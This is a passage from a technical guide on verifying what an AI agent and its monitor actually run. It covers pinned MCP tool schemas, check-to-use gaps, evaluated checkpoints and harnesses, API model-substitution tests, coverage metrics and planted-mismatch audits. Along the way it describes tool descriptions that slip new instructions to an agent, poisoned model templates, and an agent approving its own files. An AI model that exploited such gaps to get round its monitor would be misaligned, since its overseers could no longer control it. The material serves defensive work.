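| After any change to the definition | 2,004 | New behaviour behind the same definition |
| After any change to the schema | 1,197 | The same, and new descriptions |
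| When the schema allows something new | 645 | The same, new descriptions and narrower schemas |
| When old calls stop working | 617 | The same, new descriptions and the 412 compatible changes that widen a tool |

The third rule is the researchers' own. Let S be the approved schema, S′ the new one and K the arguments that carry authority. Write π(S) for the combinations of values that S lets those arguments take. The approval carries over only if

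π(S′) ⊆ π(S)

The rule treats a missing argument as a separate value that means "the server decides". The old Desktop Commander schema rejected unknown arguments, so "shell" could only be missing. The new schema allows any text for "shell", so the condition fails and the user has to approve the tool again. By default, the rule assumes that every argument carries authority, so an attacker gains nothing by giving an argument a harmless-looking name.

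This condition is harder to check than it looks. In a test with 600 artificial schema changes, an earlier version of the rule silently accepted 27 of the 330 that widened a tool. The corrected version accepted none of those, but it also flagged 123 of the 270 that did not widen one.

The company should probably use the strictest rule anyway. The agent reads each tool's description, so a new description can contain new instructions, and the researchers' rule ignores changes to the description. The monitor can also reduce the number of questions by reviewing a whole release at once instead of one tool at a time. The researchers' full collection had 1,856 releases of 45 server packages over 21 months, or about two a month for each package. A company that uses five servers would have about ten reviews a month, and fewer if it skips some releases.

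For a server that the company runs itself, the pin should cover:

- the server's package and all its dependencies, by digest
- the command and settings that start it
- the complete list of tools, with every name, description and schema exactly as the server sent it

The company's client, the program that passes calls from the agent to the server, fetches the list at the start of each session and after any notice of a change. If the list's digest differs from the approved one, the client blocks the affected tools until the monitor has read the changes.

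The package digest is the most important check here, because most of the malicious server versions in the study by King and colleagues had new code but unchanged descriptions. If someone else runs the server, the company can pin only the definitions. The operator can replace the code at any time, so the company has to decide what data and permissions to give a program it can't inspect.

### Changes between two tool calls

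Even with every tool pinned, an agent can check one thing and act on another. It might read an invoice and decide the amount is right, but someone could edit the invoice before the agent pays it. This is the same check-to-use gap, but the agent's reasoning extends it to a second or more.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a test of this from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. They kept 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls. They labelled 56 of these as vulnerable by hand, because a later call relied on data that could have changed after an earlier call read it. The agent used GPT-4o, now an old model.

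They tried three defences:

- **Rewriting the request.** A language model rephrased the user's request to encourage the agent to check and act in one step. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Watching the sequence of calls.** GPT-4o labelled pairs of tools that could form a vulnerable sequence, and a monitor stopped the agent when it was about to complete one. This caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% in the plans that the agent actually made.
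- **Fusing tools.** The researchers combined vulnerable pairs into single tools, so that the agent didn't stop to think between the two calls. In the Slack tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap shrank from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the drop amounts to about three tasks, which could easily be chance. The researchers don't explain why only 12% of runs counted as vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans did. They counted opportunities for an attack and didn't stage any attacks.

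Fusing looks the most promising of the three because it doesn't depend on a model recognising the danger. It still leaves a gap in which a program can make a change, even if a person can't. For files, a tool can close the gap completely by running the same bytes it hashed, as the launcher does for report.py. Many online services offer a similar check for records. The agent sends the version number of the invoice it read along with the payment, and the service refuses the payment if the invoice has a newer version.

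### What identifies an evaluated model

A safety evaluation is also a monitor's reading. An institute tests a model, publishes what it can do, and other people rely on the result when they decide whether to use the model or how to restrict it. The result covers the system they use only if it is the system that the institute tested. Several things determine that:

- the *weights*, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Developers save many versions during training, called checkpoints.
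- the numerical precision. A provider can store each weight in 16 bits, or in 8 or 4 to save memory, and the answers change slightly.
- the prompt template, a file that turns a conversation into the single sequence of text that the model reads.
- the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message.
- the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests.
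- the *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, decides what it remembers and limits how long it can work.

Published results often depend on which configuration was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of trials "without production safeguards", while Astra never did. The figure for Sol therefore describes a system that ordinary customers don't use, and the sentence leaves unclear whether Astra had its safeguards on.

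The best-known mismatch dates from April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, ranked Maverick second. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta's announcement mentioned this, though many readers missed it. A few days later, LMArena tested the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd.

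### One name, two checkpoints

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint with the same name had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

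The name "Claude Mythos Preview" covers more than one checkpoint, so the name alone doesn't show which test results apply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some published benchmarks tested an early internal checkpoint, while Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version on 7 April. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the newer checkpoint that AISI tested was the one partners received. AISI's first report therefore seems to describe a weaker model than the one in use when the report came out.

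The attack results alone don't prove that the newer checkpoint is better. It succeeded in six of 10 attempts, and the older one succeeded in three of 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). To reliably detect a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words).

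The later checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never done. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, a gap that large would occur by chance about 21% of the time. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found the earlier checkpoint close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the later one clearly ahead of it. So the later checkpoint is probably stronger, but AISI's 20 attempts aren't enough on their own to conclude that.

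### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had used two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it gets long.

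The two headline scores also used different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The foundation's full results separate the two effects:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | **62.7%** | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | **99.9%** |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort, the harness changes the score by at least 36 points. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affects the score. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and summarising long conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

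The news coverage mixed scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own earlier report compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol but a much smaller one.

Both of Astra's scores are correct. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. For a safety evaluation, the weaker harness is risky because it can make a dangerous model look harmless. Attackers will use the best harness they can build, so the evaluator should test with a strong one and publish enough detail for others to identify it.

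### Signed weights

If the company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, it can use its existing checks to hash the weights and compare the digest with the one in the evaluation report. Developers can also sign a list of the digests of all the files in a model's folder, using a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking those signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual.

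A model's signature has to cover its templates and configuration files as well as its weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that developers often sign the weights but treat the other files as code they can edit freely. An attacker who changes a template can then alter the model's behaviour while the weights still pass the check. This attack fails if the developer signs the whole bundle and the server verifies all of it when running the model.

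Large models are also slow to hash. The largest exceed a terabyte, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to hash them at every stage. At two gigabytes a second, hashing one terabyte takes more than eight minutes. A server can avoid repeating this by hashing the weights once, when it loads them.

A bigger difficulty is that people often run a file the developer never signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, they download a *quantized* copy, which stores each weight in about 4 bits. A third party usually makes this copy, and its digest differs from that of the signed original, so someone has to show that it derives from the original, as with the company's Python interpreter.

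Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether anyone can rebuild such files exactly. They took the 200 most-downloaded collections on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and excluded two that had no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed for an exact rebuild, and all of them left out details of the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings.

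Those settings affect the weights themselves. A quantization program divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds the result once instead of twice. This tiny difference can make the program choose a different scale, which changes the bytes in the file.

When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four collections, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on an ordinary PC processor. So publishers could fix much of the verification problem by recording more of these settings. One compiler setting produced the same bytes on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

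Requiring a rebuilt file to match exactly is much safer than accepting one that is almost the same. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could hide random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights among the differences that legitimate builds produce, and that a targeted change could escape their statistical test altogether.

### Testing what an API returns

Most companies use large models through an API (a service that takes a prompt and returns text) and never see the weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could advertise a large model but, deliberately or by mistake, answer with a smaller one, a model from another family, or a version with extra training.

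If the advertised model's weights are public, a customer can run that model and compare its answers with the provider's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of the provider's answers among the advertised model's answers to the same prompt. If the provider is running the advertised model, every rank is equally likely.

Honest providers complicate this. They choose different settings for randomness and repetition, and some add a system prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for such choices. It works in four steps:

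1. Send a few hundred prompts and collect the answers.
2. Run the real model over each answer and measure how surprising the answer is. For each token, subtract the surprise that the model would expect on average, then add up the results and divide by their standard deviation. This gives the answer's score, z.
3. Adjust the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until the scores of the whole batch average about zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings.
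4. Count the answers with z above 3. If there are more than honest settings would normally produce, flag the provider.

In one of their tests the limit was seven answers out of 200. The test flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of simulated audits across 26 services. The chance of catching a dishonest one depended on the substitute. The table shows results for a provider that advertises Qwen3.8-27B and answers 10% of 200 requests with another model:

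| Substitute | Caught with short answers | Caught with long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own service | 42% | 0% |

The test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations tried. The failures are a problem for safety evaluations, where the most likely mix-up is between two versions of the same model. When answers were short, the test also rarely flagged honest services that stored weights in 4 bits, so it can't confirm the precision of a service's weights. In 79% to 99% of audits, it flagged one provider that openly adds its own system prompt, so a warning doesn't by itself show that the provider swapped the model.

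Two earlier methods, including the rank test, caught nothing in the same comparison. But Mei and colleagues adapted those methods themselves, and they work for the company that developed the new test, so somebody else should repeat the comparison. A company that audits its provider every week should also expect false alarms, three or four a year at the worst rate the researchers measured.

### Asking the hardware

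Protected hardware can provide evidence about a model that the customer can't download. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup. For each answer, the system signs a statement linking the model's digest, the system prompt, the input and the output. The customer supplies a fresh random number with each request, so the provider can't reuse an old statement.

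The customer still needs to know which digest to expect. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that when the model is secret, the customer learns only that something with a certain digest is running. It proposes running the audit in protected hardware too. The hardware signs the audit's result together with the digest of what the audit examined, which could be source code or model weights. A customer could then check that the digest in the audit matches the one on the server, without seeing the weights. The paper's prototype is much simpler and runs a security scanner on Python code.

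The developer could run many audits and publish only the good ones. Customers can limit this by specifying in advance which tests they require.

Unlike a statistical test, digest comparison has no false-alarm rate. Attestation fails when someone breaks the chip or its firmware, and it's hard to say how often that happens. As with protected builds, the customer has to trust the chip's maker. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) also objects that the method works only on certain processors, not including Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

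A mathematical proof that the provider ran the right model would remove the need to trust the hardware. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient system its authors know of takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a normal server takes to process the prompt. Another limitation is that these proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers, so an honest provider running the ordinary version may sometimes be unable to produce one.

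| Check | What it can show | Known errors | What the customer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weight digests | These are the files that the developer signed | An honest quantized copy doesn't match | The files |
| Statistical test of outputs | The answers probably didn't all come from the advertised model | Up to 6.9% false alarms; may miss a closely related model | Public weights and a computer that can run them |
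| Hardware attestation | The server loaded weights and software with certain digests | No measured rate; fails if someone breaks the hardware | A provider that offers it, and the expected digests |

### What an API customer can establish

A customer with ordinary API access to a closed model such as Claude or GPT can't use any of these checks without the provider's help. The customer has no weights to hash or run, and the model name in the reply is only the provider's claim about which model ran.

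Some providers might sign their replies. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that link each request to its complete output, which would show whether anything altered the answer on the way but not which model produced it. *FlashProve-Next* makes the same point about signed receipts in general, since the signer is the party the customer wants to check. A receipt could still help in a dispute, because the provider can't deny having made the claim.

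If the company's monitor is a closed model, the company can also test the service directly. Every week, it can give the monitor the same set of packages, some harmless and some with planted faults, and compare the verdicts. This tests the whole system the company uses, including its safeguards and system prompt. If the results shift by more than the usual variation, something has changed, but the company can't tell whether it was the weights, the precision or a filter. If the results stay the same, the provider may still have changed something the test doesn't measure, or may be treating the test requests differently from other requests.

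The company needs the developer's cooperation to connect a published evaluation to the service. The developer can publish the digest of the weights that the evaluator tested, along with the precision, system prompt, safeguards and harness, and state whether the public service uses the same ones. The digest reveals nothing useful about the weights. Without attestation, the statement is still only a claim, but it is specific enough for an evaluator with access to the developer's systems to check.

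## Testing the monitor's coverage and handling a mismatch

The company now logs what it runs, pins the files that the monitor has read, and uses rebuilds or provenance to link other files to approved source. Each check misses some files. To test their combined coverage, the company can measure how close it comes to meeting the condition from the sales-report example, E ⊆ I ∪ D.

### Two ways to measure coverage

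*Coverage* is the share of executed digests that the monitor inspected or that someone has shown to derive from inspected files:

coverage by file = |E ∩ (I ∪ D)| ÷ |E|

Suppose last month's log has 200 distinct files and 180 of them are in I or D. Coverage by file is 90%.

This figure weights every file equally, whether it ran once or every hour. The company can also count executions, where one execution is one process loading one file. If the log has 1,000 executions and the 20 uncovered files account for 300 of them, coverage by execution is 70%.

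Coverage by file shows how much of the code has been checked and how much remains. Coverage by execution shows how often the machines ran unchecked code, which helps the company decide what to read next. If one of the 20 files accounts for 250 executions, approving it would raise coverage by execution from 70% to 95%, but coverage by file only from 90% to 90.5%.

The design software company Figma followed roughly this order when it began to control which programs could run on its employees' Macs. sysdesign-wiki's *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity* (2026), a summary of Figma's own account, describes how the company first logged every program without blocking any, then wrote rules for the programs that ran most often. The finished list had about 150 general rules, which accept anything signed by a certain developer or as a certain program, and about 80,000 rules for individual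 digests, mostly to keep up with new versions of packages.

Neither percentage measures risk. A program that steals passwords needs to run only once, so coverage by execution could be 99.9% even in a month when an attack succeeds. The company should keep the list of uncovered digests beside the two percentages and first review the files that can reach secrets or customer data.

Both figures also depend on the log. If the log omits Python scripts, as IMA's usual rules do, coverage may look nearly complete because most of the code is missing from the denominator. Code that never existed as a file has no digest, so the company has to report it separately. A file should count as covered only if its approval was in force when the file ran. Otherwise, reading the files this month could raise last month's figure.

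### Planting mismatches on purpose

High coverage doesn't prove that the checks would detect a swapped file. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide*, a guide to assessing a set of basic security measures, ranks the kinds of evidence. The best evidence comes from a simulated activity, such as trying to run a test program that the system should block. Inspecting the settings on the live system ranks second, reviewing a report or screenshot of them ranks third, and a written policy or someone's assurance ranks last. For controls on which programs may run, the guide says the only truly effective check is to try writing and running files in every location a user can reach.

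The company can test its checks by planting harmless files with known digests in place of approved ones. Each file only writes a line to a log. Someone outside the monitoring team chooses when to plant the files and keeps a list of them, so that the company can tell a test from an attack and remove every planted file afterwards. The tests should use private copies of packages, because a file planted in a public release would reach people outside the company.

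| Point of substitution | What the tester does | What should raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Replaces a source file while a test package compiles, then restores it | A rebuild on an independent machine |
| Packaging and publishing | Adds a file to a test wheel that isn't in its repository | The comparison of the wheel with the repository |
| Storage | Replaces a wheel on the company's mirror under the same name and version | The digest recorded at approval |
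| Name resolution | Points a container tag at a different image | The comparison of the received digest with the approved one |
| Loading | Saves a marked cellfmt.py next to report.py | The folder's manifest and the execution log |

Some clean files should go through the same process. *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes how Block, a financial technology company, tests the program that decides which container images may run on its servers. The program must reject images that have no signature, a signature from the wrong key, or the wrong build system in their signed metadata. It must also accept a correctly signed image, since a broken program that rejected everything would pass the other three tests. Block creates real keys and registries for these tests instead of simulating the verification step, and it reruns the tests whenever someone proposes a change to the code.

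A planted file should count as caught only if the alarm led to the right response. SLSA points out that detecting a bad artifact has little benefit unless a person or an automated system acts on it. If the storage check writes a warning to a log that nobody reads, the company should count the file as missed.

### What 60 successful tests show

Suppose the company plants 60 files and catches all of them. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of catching every file in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

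(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication, provided they had more than 30 cases. For 60 tests the bound is 3/60, or 5%, and the exact calculation gives 4.9%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that its monitor's miss rate is below about 5% for the kinds of mismatch the company planted. If the monitor had missed one of the 60, the bound would be about 7.7%.

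The 5% applies to the whole mixture of tests. If the company planted only 12 files at each of the five points, the exact bound for any one point is 22%, and an attacker can choose the weakest point. To claim a miss rate below 5% at each point separately, the company would need about 60 tests at each, or 300 in total. That is easy for swapped files on a mirror, which a script can plant, but slow for builds that take an hour.

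The tests also have to be independent. Testing sixty copies of the same altered wheel on the same server is little better than testing one, because an automated check will probably treat them all alike. The tester should vary the packages, machines, accounts and times of day.

The tests show only whether the checks can detect the kinds of mismatch that the company planted. Testing with sixty swapped wheels would not show whether the checks can detect a poisoned build cache like the one at TanStack. When the company reads about a new attack, it should add a harmless version to the tests.

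### Responding to a mismatch

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guidance on security incidents, doesn't set out a detailed procedure because the details change too often and vary too much between organisations. But a mismatch is a narrow enough problem to handle with a fixed order of steps.

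Suppose the server that produces the sales report is meant to use the approved tablekit 2.3 wheel, which has the digest 4d8e, but its launcher finds a wheel with the digest 8b13.

1. **Hold execution.** The launcher refuses to install the wheel. If the file were already running, the company would disconnect the machine from the network and suspend the process, because ending it would erase the evidence in memory.
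2. **Preserve both files and the logs.** The company copies 8b13, 4d8e, the execution log and the download records to a place where nobody can run or edit them. This has to come before anyone reinstalls or cleans up. OVHcloud deleted its tampered files before anyone had archived them, so outside researchers could not analyse the malware, as Help Net Security reports.
3. **Compare the files.** Here, diffoscope shows that every file inside the two wheels is identical and only the dates in the archive differ.
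4. **Classify the cause.** The company suspects that its own mirror repacked the wheel. It gives the mirror a fresh copy of 4d8e, and the mirror again produces a wheel that differs only in its dates.
5. **Trace where the file went.** The company searches the logs of all its machines for 8b13. Searching for "tablekit 2.3" would also find machines with the approved wheel.
6. **Record the outcome.** The record includes both digests, the cause, the evidence for it and what the company changed.

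In the fourth step, the company should accept a harmless explanation only after reproducing the difference or confirming the explanation through a source that the attacker could not have changed along with the file. If nobody can find a cause, the company should treat the mismatch as an attack until it knows more.

When the cause is malicious, the search in the fifth step has to go beyond the machine where the alarm was raised. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search may let an incident continue unnoticed on other machines. The search should include the other files the attacker's program created, since those have different digests. The company then restores clean files and changes any passwords and keys the program could have read.

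The guidance also recommends considering known false positives before declaring an incident, which requires a precise record of them. The best fix is to remove the cause of the false positive, in this case by stopping the mirror from repacking wheels. If the company can't do that, it can write an exception for the exact difference it found, because an exception for "tablekit date problems" would be too broad.

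Figma removes many harmless alarms with a program that fetches the current digests of about 200 packages from Homebrew and GitHub every 30 minutes and adds them to the list of permitted programs. This suits a company that mainly wants to block software from unknown sources. But like other automatic updates, it permits whatever those sources currently offer, so the sales-report company should use such a program only to find new versions for the monitor to read.

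### Whether to block or alert

A mismatch is evidence against a file, so the company should block it until someone has explained the difference. Missing evidence is harder to handle, such as when a package has no attestation or the service that checks signatures is down. The company can then block the file, or let it run and send an alert.

Blocking a harmless file delays work. Alerting avoids the delay, but an alert may arrive after a malicious program has sent the company's passwords elsewhere. Suppose one in 300 held files is malicious and each delay costs $200 in lost work. The company then loses $60,000 to delays for each attack it stops. If alerts would come too late to prevent any damage, blocking is worthwhile when an average attack would cost more than $60,000. If alerts would prevent half the damage, the threshold rises to $120,000. The company will have to guess the cost of an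 attack, but for a service that handles customer data, it would probably exceed either figure.

Google's Borg system, which starts more than four billion containers a week, checks each job before launching it and in most cases blocks those that fail. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains that code with access to sensitive data must normally come from the company's source repository through a build that leaves provenance. Services without such access may have looser rules. At least once a day, another check looks for running jobs that no longer meet the current rules. It alerts the service's owners but doesn't stop the job, since stopping a working service could do more harm than letting it run on an outdated approval.

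In an emergency, Google's engineers can override the block if they give a reason. The system then notifies the security team and the service's owners, and logs a reference to a snapshot of the code so that someone can later inspect exactly what ran. Without an override, people who urgently need to repair a service might look for a way to switch off the whole check.

Google started with alerts only. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that this revealed existing problems without interrupting anything, but that the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now usually start with blocking, after a short trial to confirm that the rules are correct. Lees and Chuvakin still recommend a trial without blocking for companies with existing systems.

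Figma moved from logging to blocking in stages over about three months. It started with the 10% of users who had run no unknown programs in the past month, and left most engineers and data scientists until last because their tools create new programs on each laptop. During the change, anyone could switch their own laptop back to logging while the security team investigated. Figma removed that option when blocking reached everyone.

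It also made blocks quick to resolve. An employee whose program is blocked gets a message, and if automated malware checks find nothing, the employee can approve the program for that laptop. Over 90% of blocks are resolved this way, and 95% of users get at most about four blocks a week. The sales-report company would have to prevent the agent from using the approval button, or the agent could approve its own files. A program approved this way has passed a scan, but no monitor has read it, so the company should not add it to I.

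When the checking service fails, the operator must choose between letting everything through ("fail open") and refusing everything ("fail closed"). Google Cloud offers customers both settings. Failing open keeps services running, but it lets an attacker get past the checking service by overloading it. At Block, the check has ten seconds to verify all the images in a request, and the request normally fails if the check doesn't answer in time. For some system components the check fails open instead, and Block has an alert for when this happens.

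Block also separates lasting failures from temporary ones. A missing signature is a lasting failure, so the system stores that result for up to an hour. A network timeout may clear, so the system doesn't store it and checks again on the next request. The system refuses the image at first in both cases, but a temporary failure doesn't keep a good image out for long.

| Missing evidence | Blocking makes more sense when | Alerting makes more sense when |
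|---|---|---|
| No verdict on the file | The file will run with access to secrets, or nobody is watching the agent | The file runs in a container without secrets or network access |
| No attestation | Earlier releases of the package had one | The package has never had one and the monitor has read the published file |
| No answer from the checking service | The job can wait for another attempt | A delay would endanger people or prolong an outage |
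| A new check with an unknown false-alarm rate | The trial has ended and people can resolve a block quickly | The trial is still running |

### A checklist for the auditor

An auditor checking whether the company has done this work should run tests wherever possible instead of asking for descriptions. The Australian Signals Directorate distinguishes an ineffective control from one the assessor could not see well enough to judge, which it calls "no visibility". The auditor should make the same distinction and not pass an item just because they found no fault. The work is complete only if every item passes.

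1. The company has a written list of the layers it checks and the layers it trusts without checking, and a named person has accepted the second part.
2. The auditor runs a new, harmless Python script under the agent's account. Its digest appears in a log that the agent can't edit.
3. The auditor picks 60 digests at random from the execution log. For each one, the company produces a verdict or a derivation record that was in force when the file ran, or shows that the digest was already on its list of uncovered files.
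4. For one file in D, the auditor repeats the rebuild or verifies the provenance. The source commit matches one that the monitor approved.
5. The auditor changes one byte of an approved file and tries to run it, then tries to run an unapproved file from every folder that the agent's account can write to. All the attempts fail.
6. The auditor changes one word in a skill's instructions and one in the description of a tool on a test server. The agent can't use either until the monitor has approved the change.
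7. The auditor recalculates coverage by file and by execution from the raw logs and gets the company's figures.
8. The company has results from planted mismatches at all five points, with the number of tests, the misses and the upper bound for each point.
9. For the most recent real mismatch, the company still has both files and the logs, evidence for the cause and a list of the machines that received the file.
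10. Each exception covers a specific difference or file and has a reason, an owner and an end date no more than a year away.
11. The auditor disconnects the checking service on a test system. New jobs are blocked or allowed as the written policy requires, and the right person receives an alert.
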